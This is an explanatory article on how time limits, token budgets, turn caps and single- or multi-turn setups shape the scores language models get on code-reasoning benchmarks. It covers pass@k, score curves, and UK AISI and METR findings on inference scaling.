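# How time limits and single-turn or multi-turn testing change code-reasoning scores

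## What a code-reasoning test measures and how it is set up

Code reasoning is the ability to work out what a program will do and to use that understanding to write or repair programs. Researchers measure it in large language models (AI systems that produce text, including code) with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of grading each answer. The public usually sees the result as one percentage per model, but that percentage also depends on the test conditions, including how long the model may work, how much text it may write, and whether it must answer once or can run its code, look at the result and try again. Evaluators disagree about how to set these conditions and how to interpret the resulting scores.

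### The tasks

In output prediction, the model receives a short program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, gives the example of a function that finds the most frequent numbers in a list and returns how many times they occur in total. For the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 the answer is 4, since 3 and 4 each occur twice.

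In input prediction, the model is given a program's output and must find an input that produces it. More than one input can be correct. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that printed 80 when its input was 80 and 970. Four models answered 54 and 3, which also makes the program print 80, because one loop counts up to 54 and the next adds 26. A grader that compared text would mark all four wrong, so the grader has to run the program on the model's answer.

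In a contest problem, the model writes a program from a description alone, and the grader runs it on hidden test cases. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with the frequency problem. Their first program counts how many numbers share the top frequency but does not multiply by that frequency, so it returns 2 instead of 4. If only the first answer counts, the model fails the problem. In what they call self-repair, the model is shown the error and tries again, and adding the multiplication fixes the program.

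In the last type, the model repairs a real code base. Each task in FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, consists of a software project's files and one issue, which is a written request for a change, such as a user's report that a calendar function rejects 29 February. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the model works on its own in an isolated computing environment, and hidden tests and a list of criteria from someone who maintains the project determine the grade.

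Skill at one of these tasks may not carry over to another. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment in which Meta added records of Python programs running to a small model's training data. The model's score on output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

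### One attempt, from prompt to grade

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, December 2025) is a useful example of how a model attempts a problem because the benchmark's setup is very simple. It contains 156 computer-science problems for which nobody knows the best solution. One of them, Treasure Packing, describes twelve kinds of treasure, each with a value, a mass and a volume, and a bag that limits the total mass and volume. The model must write a program that makes the total value of the treasure in the bag as high as possible.

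Each attempt starts with a prompt, and the evaluator's choice of prompt affects the score. On another FrontierCS problem, which involves packing irregular blocks into a rectangle, GPT-5 wrote invalid code in about 30% of attempts and otherwise scored between 20 and 70 out of 100. When Mang and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to keep track of the rectangle in a two-dimensional array, invalid attempts fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored 80 to 85. Choosing the prompt is part of elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, including setting the prompt, the tools, the limits and the number of tries.

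Most current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls roughly how long that chain gets. A token budget is a stricter limit on how much text the model may read and write on one problem, counted in tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one). FrontierCS used different settings for different models. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran at "high" effort. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were limited to 32,000 output tokens, with 20,000 of those set aside for reasoning. The two Gemini models used a setting that leaves the amount of reasoning to the model. Mang and colleagues probably could not have made these settings equal, since each company offers its own controls and "high" effort means a different amount of computation at different companies.

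The time limit is the wall-clock time a model has for one problem, including time spent waiting for the server and for commands to finish. An attempt that reaches the limit before the model finishes is a timeout. FrontierCS allowed 20 minutes per request, which was its time limit because each attempt was a single request.

Clock time depends on how busy the server is as well as how fast the model is. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), therefore also tracks working time. UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* defines this as clock time minus known waiting, such as the pause before retrying when a provider limits the rate of requests. The sample configuration in UK AISI's *Setting Limits* allows ten minutes of working time, with thirty minutes of clock time as a backstop and three minutes for any single command. Prime Intellect, which publishes software for running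 such tests, ignores the time limits written into one common family of tasks unless the user turns them on. Its reason is that enforcing them mixes up the model's ability with the speed of the machines serving it.

A turn is one message from the model followed by a reply from a tool, a grader or a user. FrontierCS is a single-turn test because the model's first answer is final and the model has no code editor, Python or test results to consult. In a multi-turn test, the model receives new information after its first message and can act on it.

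Multi-turn tests need a harness (some authors say scaffold), the software that passes the model the task, runs its commands, returns the results and controls when the run stops. The evaluator also has more to decide: which tools the model gets, how many turns or tool calls it may use (the turn cap), how many answers it may submit, and whether it is told if a submitted answer was right (correctness feedback). UK AISI's *inspect ai* has separate settings for messages, tokens, turns, clock time, working time and money, and an evaluator can leave any of them unset.

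*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is set up very differently from its predecessor, FrontierCS, although the same team made both. It takes the code behind a published paper, deletes the paper's contribution and has the model rebuild it. The model has five hours and may submit between 3 and 100 trial versions, depending on the task. It gets a score for each one, then names a final version for grading.

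### The program has a clock of its own

Once the model submits its program for Treasure Packing, the grader runs it. The program must return a valid answer within one second, using at most 1,024 megabytes of memory, or it scores zero. That one second is the program run limit. Readers regularly confuse it with the time limit, which is the twenty minutes the model has to write the program. A model can spend nineteen of those minutes writing a program that finishes instantly. When Jain and colleagues list "time-limit errors" among the feedback a model may receive in self-repair, they mean that the program ran too slowly, regardless of how long the model took to write it.

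Shortening the program's run limit makes the problem harder without reducing the time the model has to solve it. The expert solution to Treasure Packing keeps improving its selection until its one-second limit runs out, so what makes a good solution depends on the limit.

Task formats tend to set separate time limits for the model and the grading. The sample file in Harbor's *Task Difference*, which documents a widely used format for agent tasks, has one timeout for the agent (the model working through its harness) and another for the verifier that grades the result. Grading can take far less or far more time than the model has. In FrontierCS 2, the model always has five hours, while the final grading may take from two minutes to thirty hours. In a multi-turn test, though, when the model runs its own slow program to see what happens, the wait counts against the model's time limit.

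### From attempts to a score

Models give different answers on different tries, so evaluators often collect several. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Making exactly k attempts and checking whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate, and Chen and colleagues supplied the usual remedy in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Collect a larger number of attempts n, count the c correct ones, and compute

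pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over the problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the pool are all failures. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut of working from pass@1 alone, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 0.83, and on average it comes out too low.

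The pass@k formula assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. Five tries are therefore not pass@5 if the model sees what went wrong after each one. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Jain and colleagues, for example, report self-repair as pass@1 even though the model may have written two programs.

"Pass" also means different things in different tests. In FrontierCS a program passes if it beats a trivial baseline, whereas in FrontierCS 2 it must beat the original researchers' code on every measure and every hidden workload. Because FrontierCS grades on a scale from 0 to 100, Mang and colleagues also report Score@k, the best score in k attempts. On Treasure Packing, a simple greedy program scores 0 and the expert's program scores 100; GPT-5 scored 74.

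Such a score measures how good a program a model writes in one attempt, at the settings it had, within twenty minutes and without testing anything. That is a real ability, and the measurement is repeatable. The scores themselves are now out of date. The best model on the contest-style problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29 against 95 for human experts, and newer models have since replaced every model in the table.

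The score's limitations are less dated. A zero can result from a wrong program, a slow program or the model running out of time, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. A "high" effort setting doesn't guarantee a model's best work either. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 at medium effort and 12.6 at high in a separate comparison by Mang and colleagues. A score based on one answer is also a poor guide to what the same model would do with feedback. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on a later, 172-problem version of FrontierCS. With a single call, the model averaged 20.6, and more than half its solutions scored zero. With 50 calls, inside a search program that scores candidate solutions and builds on them, it averaged 61.3, about three times as high. Some of that gain comes from having 50 tries instead of one, not from feedback, but the single-call score was still far below what GPT-5 could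 achieve.

Evaluators can also report a score curve, which shows the score as a function of the time or tokens allowed, instead of a single score at one limit.

### Why the short tests wore out

For a while limits hardly mattered, because the standard tests were so short. CRUXEval, the best-known test of output prediction, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines each. *STEPWISE-CODEX-Bench* (Yan, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that four strong models scored 98.2%, 98.0%, 97.6% and 95.3% on it. First and third place differ by about five functions out of 800, a gap that could easily be due to chance. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on new prediction problems built from programming-practice sites, with most of the reasoning models scoring between 92% and 98%. Top scores on contest problems have also converged. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page, last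 updated in September 2026, shows the top three models within about one point of each other near 90%, and the company has stopped running the test on new models.

Longer programs bring the differences back. Yan and colleagues had models count every basic operation a program performs, and on their hard set, which averages 69 operations, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from its 98.2% on CRUXEval to 67.3%, eleven points behind OpenAI's o3. Liu and colleagues found that average accuracy at output prediction halved, from 72% to 36%, between simple code and complex code from real projects. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the strongest setting scored 93.0% on short runs and 77.0% when a different input made the same program run for longer. In one case the short input meant 5 passes through a loop and the long one 1,002. (The new input also changes the numbers involved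 and the path through the code, so length may not be the whole cause.)

A model without tools has to write out those steps or find a shortcut, and writing takes tokens and time. Limits that made no difference on a ten-line function can therefore start to affect scores. Yan and colleagues capped every model at 16,000 tokens, so a model that needed more would lose the point even if its reasoning contained no mistakes. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* allowed up to an hour per prediction with reasoning on and half an hour with it off. It also reports scores under two ways of handling 49 requests that returned nothing, and the choice moved one setting only from 25.2% to 24.5%. Those tasks are still short compared with later ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark whose tasks run for up to 20 hours each, which makes the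 decision about when to stop part of the test.

There are three views on how to set limits. The first is that every model should face the same fixed limit, because otherwise the comparison is unfair. The second is that fixed limits hide what models can do by stopping them too early. The third is that a score describes the model together with its test system, whatever the limit.

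## The case for one fixed limit for every model

The main reason to give every model the same time limit is that otherwise a reader of the scores can't tell whether the winner was better or just had longer. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, had to defend this rule in September 2025, after finding that a company called OpenBlock Labs had changed the timeouts in a submission that seemed to qualify for first place on the leaderboard. Terminal-Bench (2025) replied that a leaderboard is useful only if it evaluates each entry equally, so entrants must solve the same tasks under the same time constraints. OpenBlock Labs said it hadn't known about the rule and resubmitted shortly afterwards. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* still lists the episode as an instance of cheating, and its *Submitting to the Leaderboard* tells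 entrants to keep the default timeouts for both the agent and the tests. Anthropic extends the argument to hardware, saying that agents with different time limits and computing resources "aren't taking the same test".

A shared limit also makes a result easy to repeat and caps the cost. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) gives every model 250 steps and two hours per task on SWE-bench Verified, and counts any run that goes over as unsolved. One pass through the benchmark's 500 tasks takes at most 1,000 hours of agent time per model. Without a limit, an agent stuck in a loop could keep spending money until somebody noticed.

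### Speed as part of the skill

Some evaluators want the limit to affect the score. Pinchuk (2026), in *TML-bench*, tested ten models with downloadable weights on four contests from Kaggle, a site where entrants build programs that predict hidden values from tables of data, such as which customers will leave a bank. Each model had 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to read the task, train a predictor, improve it and write out its predictions. Pinchuk used several limits on the grounds that producing a fast baseline and improving it step by step are different capabilities. On this view, scores under a four-minute limit are a valid measure of ability, because the test is meant to measure how well a model works in four minutes.

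A run that exceeded its time limit counted as a timeout, even if the agent had already written a predictions file. Every model used the same harness, had no internet access, and needed five successful runs at every setting to appear in the main results. The whole suite cost about $10 to run, so someone without a laboratory's budget could check it.

More time helped on average. In 23 of the 40 pairings of a model with a contest, the result never got worse as the limit rose from 240 to 600 to 1,200 seconds. If the differences were pure noise, we would expect this in about seven pairings. But some gains were very small. In the bank contest, the best median score rose from 0.9267 at 240 seconds to 0.9280 at 1,200, where 1 is perfect.

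TML-bench supports stating the time limit better than it measures the limit's effect. The 1,200-second runs used different instructions, which focused on XGBoost, a popular prediction method, so nobody can separate the effect of the extra time from that of the instructions. The performance score includes only successful runs, so it doesn't penalize models that often time out, though the success rate is reported separately. The main leaderboard uses each model's best result across the three limits, which hides the difference between fast and slow work that the limits were supposed to reveal.

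### How often the limit matters

Defenders of fixed limits can also point out that many limits barely affect the scores. If almost every run finishes within two hours, a two-hour limit will produce nearly the same scores as a three-hour one.

The clearest example for coding agents comes from *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues slowed down working web applications made of several connected services, then gave each agent up to two hours to make them fast again. They didn't vary this limit, but they recorded how much of it the agents used. Across nine combinations of model and harness, the average run lasted between 7.7 and 18.0 minutes, or 6.4% to 15.0% of the limit. The 1,755 runs took about 369 hours in total, out of a possible 3,510.

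Timeouts explain only 11 of the 982 runs that scored zero. In 478 of the 982, the agent made valid changes that didn't speed the system up. One agent looked at the main bottleneck, decided to leave it alone, and stopped after nine minutes. A longer limit wouldn't have changed that result, and a one-hour limit would probably have produced almost the same scores.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the time limit, but only after the runs were over. It re-scored the attempts under 17 time caps, up to the original 9,300 seconds, counting a correct answer as a failure if it arrived after the cap. Three models answered maths, science and general-knowledge questions, either alone or inside one of three harnesses. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, question set and setup, some lower cap preserved at least 99% of the original accuracy. This isn't very surprising, since the median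 attempt took between 217 and 429 seconds depending on the setup, less than a twentieth of the original limit.

Zhou and colleagues also found that rankings stayed the same in all eight of the groups they could compare. But they compared rankings only across caps at which every setup kept 99% of its accuracy, so the rankings had little room to change. They also ranked four ways of running one model, not different models. And re-scoring can't show what a model would have done if it had been told it had less time. The result supports the claim that one generous limit is about as good as another, at least on questions with a single short answer, but it doesn't support that claim for tight limits or for code.

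A third result concerns the program run limit, not the model's own time limit. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of similar problems. One problem in each pair has a known fast method, and the other is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the input grows. In one pair, the task is to check whether the points of a network can be coloured so that linked points differ. This is easy with two colours but NP-complete with three.

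Sayeedi and colleagues had twelve models each write one program per problem, then scored the programs for the NP-complete problems under run limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. Mean pass@1 rose from 28.5% at 1 second to 31.9% at 10 seconds. No model gained more than 5.1 points, and only one model overtook another.

Crashes and wrong answers caused most of the failures on the NP-complete problems. Crashes made up 44.1% of failed test cases, wrong answers 33.2% and programs that ran too long 22.7%. Nearly half of all crashes came from malformed code, including code that broke off before the end. Output was capped at 32,768 tokens, so the token cap may have lowered some models' scores more than the run limit did, though the analysis doesn't separate broken-off code from other malformed code. The models were given the run limits in advance but wrote only one program for all four, so it's also unclear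 whether they would have chosen a different method if told they had a full ten seconds.

In other tests the limit does matter, and it can affect one model far more than another. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports on two models doing coding tasks under a time limit, which stopped 12.6% of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3% of the smaller model's. With longer tasks, the limit can also change how the models rank, as *OWE-Bench* (2026) found when it varied the time limit on engineering work.

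### Equal time is not equal work

The main objection to a shared time limit is that models generate text at different speeds and need different amounts of it. Suppose two models each run at 50 tokens a second. The first solves a problem in 20,000 tokens, which takes 400 seconds. The second needs 60,000 tokens, which takes 1,200 seconds, so a ten-minute limit stops it halfway through. On a server that produces 150 tokens a second, the second model would finish the same answer in 400 seconds and get the point.

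Writing speed matters less when the agent spends most of its time running code. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) split the clock time of agent runs into writing and tool use, and found that tools took 54% to 73% of the time for every model. A server that writes twice as fast would therefore shorten the whole run by only 14% to 23%. In a single-turn test, there are no tools to wait for, so the same server would halve the run time. The paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the time limit than the open models, even though it took fewer steps per minute, so writing speed can't explain all of the effect.

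A defender of time limits can accept all this and reply that speed is worth measuring, because users have to wait for the server and some tasks have real deadlines. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, cites a result from an earlier benchmark, Gaia2, where removing the delay while one model was writing raised its score on time-sensitive tasks from 0.0% to 34.4%. The 0.0% would be useful to a company choosing a service for such tasks, but it would mislead someone asking which model reasons better about code, and it could go out of date as soon as the provider bought faster chips.

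Evaluators who want to compare reasoning can keep a shared limit and make it long enough for the slowest model. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, sets its time limit to at least 1.5 times what its slowest model would need to read the largest prompts and use its whole output budget. That model wrote 6.9 tokens a second. With an output budget of 60,000 tokens, writing alone would take it about 2.4 hours, so the limit would be at least 3.6 hours. Similarly, the developers of Terminal-Bench 4.0 ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts than version 3.0, which the developers consider a reduction in noise.

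A loose limit is a good solution, but it gives up part of the original case, because a limit that rarely stops a model can't measure speed and allows much more spending than a tight one. Pinchuk's 240 seconds and *AGIBenchmark*'s hours both apply equally to every model, but a tight limit measures how well a model works in a hurry, while a loose one mostly protects the evaluator from runs that never end.

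### Seconds, tokens, turns or money

Limits don't have to be in seconds, and the choice of unit decides which differences between models the test ignores.

| Unit of the limit | What it makes equal | Whom it favours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Waiting time | Models on fast servers; models that write little | Whether the delay comes from the model or the server |
| Tokens | Amount of text | Models that reason briefly; models on slow servers | The computing behind each token, and time spent running code |
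| Turns | Number of actions | Models that think at length before each action, or put several commands into one | How much the model writes within a turn |
| Money | Spending | Models with low prices; harnesses that reuse text cheaply | The gap between a provider's price and the work done |

Time and token use can diverge even for a single model. On competition maths problems, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B used 24.6% fewer output tokens inside the OpenCode harness than it did alone, but took 49.6% longer, so the harness would look efficient under a token budget but slow under a time limit. Token budgets also have their own fairness problem. *AGIBenchmark* had to raise its output limits before the main runs because the earlier ones were cutting off successful work by models that reason at length by default.

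Server speed does not affect a turn cap. In *CoworkerBench*, each turn takes 30 simulated seconds by default, whichever model takes it, so the 200 turns allowed use up at most 100 simulated minutes. Two models that make the same sequence of calls therefore face the same simulated working day. A turn uses the same simulated time whether the model writes 100 tokens or 10,000 before it acts. Models that work in small steps do badly under this kind of limit. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the typical run under the longer time budget took 36 steps for the smallest of three Qwen models and 24 for the two larger ones. A cap of 30 turns would have cut off more than half of the small model's runs, but not the typical run of the larger ones.

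A spending limit comes closest to what a customer cares about, but it depends on a price list. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits each run to ten hours and five million tokens, with tokens weighted roughly by cost. An output token counts twice as much as a new input token, and an input token cached from an earlier request counts a tenth as much. Zhang and colleagues used their provider's weights, under which an output token counts four times as much as a new input token. Under the first set of weights, a run that reads a million new tokens and writes 100,000 costs the same as one that reads 500,000 and writes 350,000. Under the second, the run that writes more costs about 36% more. Spending also depends on the harness. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, Claude Code used 2.8 times as many weighted tokens as OpenCode with the same three models, so a spending limit could stop a model because of software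 that somebody else wrote.

### Charging time by the token

One reply to the speed objection keeps the time pressure but takes the server out of it. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested models on 50 web tasks and games that carry on while the model is thinking, such as placing a winning bid before an auction closes. Under their token clock, a model that writes n tokens before it acts has its action delayed by

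Δt = n / κ

where κ is the number of tokens that make up one simulated second. They set κ to 64 in the main experiments, so 640 tokens cost ten seconds on any server. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) had already measured time in tokens for games, allowing between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens per step, partly to keep differences in hardware out of the results.

The choice of clock affected the ranking. Tang and colleagues compared six models, including two streaming models, which companies design to respond quickly to live input. At high reasoning effort, the streaming models came third and joint fourth on the ordinary clock, and fifth and sixth on the token clock. Fast servers had probably helped them on the ordinary clock. But most of the time pressure on the other models didn't come from slow servers. Claude Opus 5 completed 14% of tasks on the ordinary clock, 30%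 on the token clock and 70% when the clock stopped while it was thinking.

The token clock therefore resolves only half of the objection. In the earlier example, the 60,000-token answer would take 937.5 simulated seconds at 64 tokens per second on any server, so a ten-minute limit would still stop it. A model that needs more text is still at a disadvantage, but now because of the length of its output rather than the speed of its server. Whether that is fair depends on whether the evaluator thinks long reasoning should be penalized, and the exchange rate between tokens and simulated time sets the size of the penalty. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 30% at 32 tokens per second to 62% when tokens took no simulated time.

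Using this clock for code also poses practical problems. Tang and colleagues had to exclude some models because their providers don't report token counts. The clock also ignores how long an action takes to carry out, which is reasonable for a mouse click, but a coding agent may spend more than half its time running programs and tests. An evaluator would have to count that time separately, and the score would again depend on the machine's speed.

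## The case that fixed limits hide what models can do

A limit can treat every model equally and still stop all of them too early. UK AISI, which makes the Inspect software, thinks this now happens often enough to make many published scores misleading. So do some researchers at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. They argue first that when a model gets a zero for running out of time or tokens, this shows only that it hadn't succeeded yet.

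Statisticians call this a censored result. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) puts it in symbols: if an agent needs T interactions to complete a task and its budget is C, the evaluator observes only

min(T, C)

If a model needs 80 interactions to solve a task (T = 80) and the limit is 50 (C = 50), the record contains 50 interactions and no success. It would look the same if T were 51 or 5,000, or if the model could never do the task. A failure at the limit therefore proves neither inability nor hidden ability. Testers can find out more by raising the limit and counting how many failures become successes.

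Until recently, a bigger token budget mostly added expense without improving results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, reports that models from around November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of UK AISI's tasks.

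The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points per doubling. The 5% is accurate for a budget of 2 million tokens, but it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats any score as a lower bound if the success rate is still rising as the budget grows.

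Hacking tasks may be unusual, though. The March post itself cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks might not respond the same way.

### The June 2026 experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the question in software and other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Their main experiment tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of the five benchmarks cover software work: Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 86 tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, from which they used 100 repairs to real projects. The others were FrontierMath (hard mathematics), HealthBench (medical advice) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). They also reused UK AISI's results on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step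 attack on a company network.

Each attempt could use up to 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, and 5 or 10 million on the other three. The hacking tests allowed 50 and 100 million. These limits are smaller than they look because they count everything the model reads, and an agent typically rereads its history at every turn. A run of 100 turns with an average history of 50,000 tokens uses 5 million. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary written by the model, so the model could keep working.

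In the main experiment, every model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five attempts the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it was told only that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended when the tokens ran out or the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Attempts with correctness feedback also ended at the first right answer.

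McFadyen and colleagues then turned the attempts into a score curve. For each attempt i, they found κᵢ, the number of tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. At a token budget of t, the attempt counts as

Sᵢ(t) = 0 if t < κᵢ, and 1 if t ≥ κᵢ

An attempt that never succeeds stays at 0. (HealthBench gives part marks, so there an attempt counts for its best score, from the point where the model reached it.) The curve is the mean over all N attempts:

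S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose a model makes five attempts. It succeeds in three of them, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

One set of long runs therefore gives a score for every smaller budget. This method has the same weakness as Zhou and colleagues' re-scoring, because the models weren't told about the smaller budgets. The score also can't fall as the budget grows, because an attempt that has succeeded once keeps its point whatever the model submits afterwards.

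### Twenty-five per cent or one point?

The institute has published two results on software tasks that seem to contradict each other. The *More compute, more capability* post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues report that going beyond the usual budgets added 1.3 points on one benchmark and 0.3 on the other.

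| Benchmark | Usual published budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 0.93 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.47 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

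The two results start from different budgets. Published Terminal-Bench limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, and SWE-Bench Pro evaluators allow between 50 and 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by checking how many their own models had used when each limit would have stopped them, then measured the gain from the highest converted limit. The 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro are therefore the gain from 16 to 30 million tokens, a range entirely above the blog's. On Terminal-Bench, the two ranges overlap only between 7.3 and 10 million tokens.

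So most of the 25% gain probably comes within budgets that some evaluators already allow. Stopping at 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro barely lowers scores, but stopping at 50 may lower them a lot. It is hard to tell how much, because the blog doesn't say whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. The models averaged about 66% on both benchmarks at the full budgets, so the score at 1 million tokens would be roughly 53% if the gain is relative and 41% if it is in points.

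The 1.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench also looks small partly because the token budget grew by only 37%, from 7.3 to 10 million. If the curve kept that slope, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points, compared with about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro. Half of the tasks on Terminal-Bench have a limit of 15 minutes or less, so the usual budget for a typical task is probably much closer to 1 million tokens than to 7 million.

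McFadyen and colleagues also checked how steep each curve still was at the end. They took the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted it to points per tenfold increase, and treated anything under 1 point as flat. On Terminal-Bench, none of the six models had flattened by 10 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, some had and some hadn't, with no clear pattern. All six had flattened on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

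The larger gains outside software are uncertain. FrontierMath had only twelve problems, so each was worth about eight points, and the margins of error on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains.

### Fixed budgets cut off long tasks first

A low budget doesn't affect all tasks equally. UK AISI compared the tokens that agents need with the time that skilled people need, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. METR gets most of its human times by paying professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible and averaging the successful attempts. For the agents, UK AISI took the cheapest successful run on each task, so that wasteful runs wouldn't distort the comparison. The relationship is roughly

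tokens = a × hᵇ

where h is the human time in hours, a is the number of tokens a one-hour task needs, and b is between 0.7 and 1.0.

If a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens, an eight-hour task needs 8 million when b is 1.0 and about 4.3 million when b is 0.7. With a cap of 2.5 million, the model could finish tasks of up to 2.5 hours in the first case and 3.7 hours in the second. It would fail longer tasks even if it was capable of doing them. On a benchmark that mixes short and long tasks, its score would make it look unable to do tasks longer than about three hours.

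Real tasks vary a lot around this line. UK AISI's own rule of thumb (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) also rises faster than the formula, which allows at most a 60-fold increase from a minute to an hour. And the data include only tasks that some agent solved. It is still plausible that longer tasks generally need more tokens, since they usually have more steps. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On work that would take an engineer weeks, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't.

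The token cap strongly affects time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of task it can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the time humans take to do tasks that the model is expected to complete 80% of the time. On UK AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

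METR still limits tokens and time, and runs each task six times within those limits. But before publishing a result, it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

### Newer models can lose more

Token limits lower the scores of models that could keep making progress more than those of models that get stuck early, because extra tokens don't help a stuck model. UK AISI therefore argues that low limits make AI progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, its estimated trend in hacking ability is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

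The evidence for software is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared six models in 15 pairs, each with an older and a newer model. On Terminal-Bench, the newer model gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens in 12 of the 15 pairs, counting from the point where it began to solve tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, it did so in only 9, which is close to chance.

Newer models also have an advantage at low budgets. They began solving tasks earlier in 11 of the 15 pairs on Terminal-Bench and 10 of 15 on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks they could solve, the newest models wrote about a third fewer tokens than the oldest on Terminal-Bench and about a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. A low cap therefore hides the most ability in a model that can do long tasks but still needs many tokens to do them.

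As models become more efficient, a token cap may stop affecting their scores on a given set of tasks. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest short-form hacking tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. These tasks were too easy for a bigger budget to reveal much about either model. On The Last Ones, a harder test, larger budgets eventually stopped raising scores for Mythos Preview and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score and Sonnet 4.5 at a low one, so a plateau can mean that a model has almost finished the test or that it is stuck.

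### Twenty tool calls

A cap on turns can hide ability, just as a cap on tokens can. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, included problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing programs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could run Python and C++ code on these problems but were allowed only 20 tool calls each. In September 2025, that limit was more than enough for every model.

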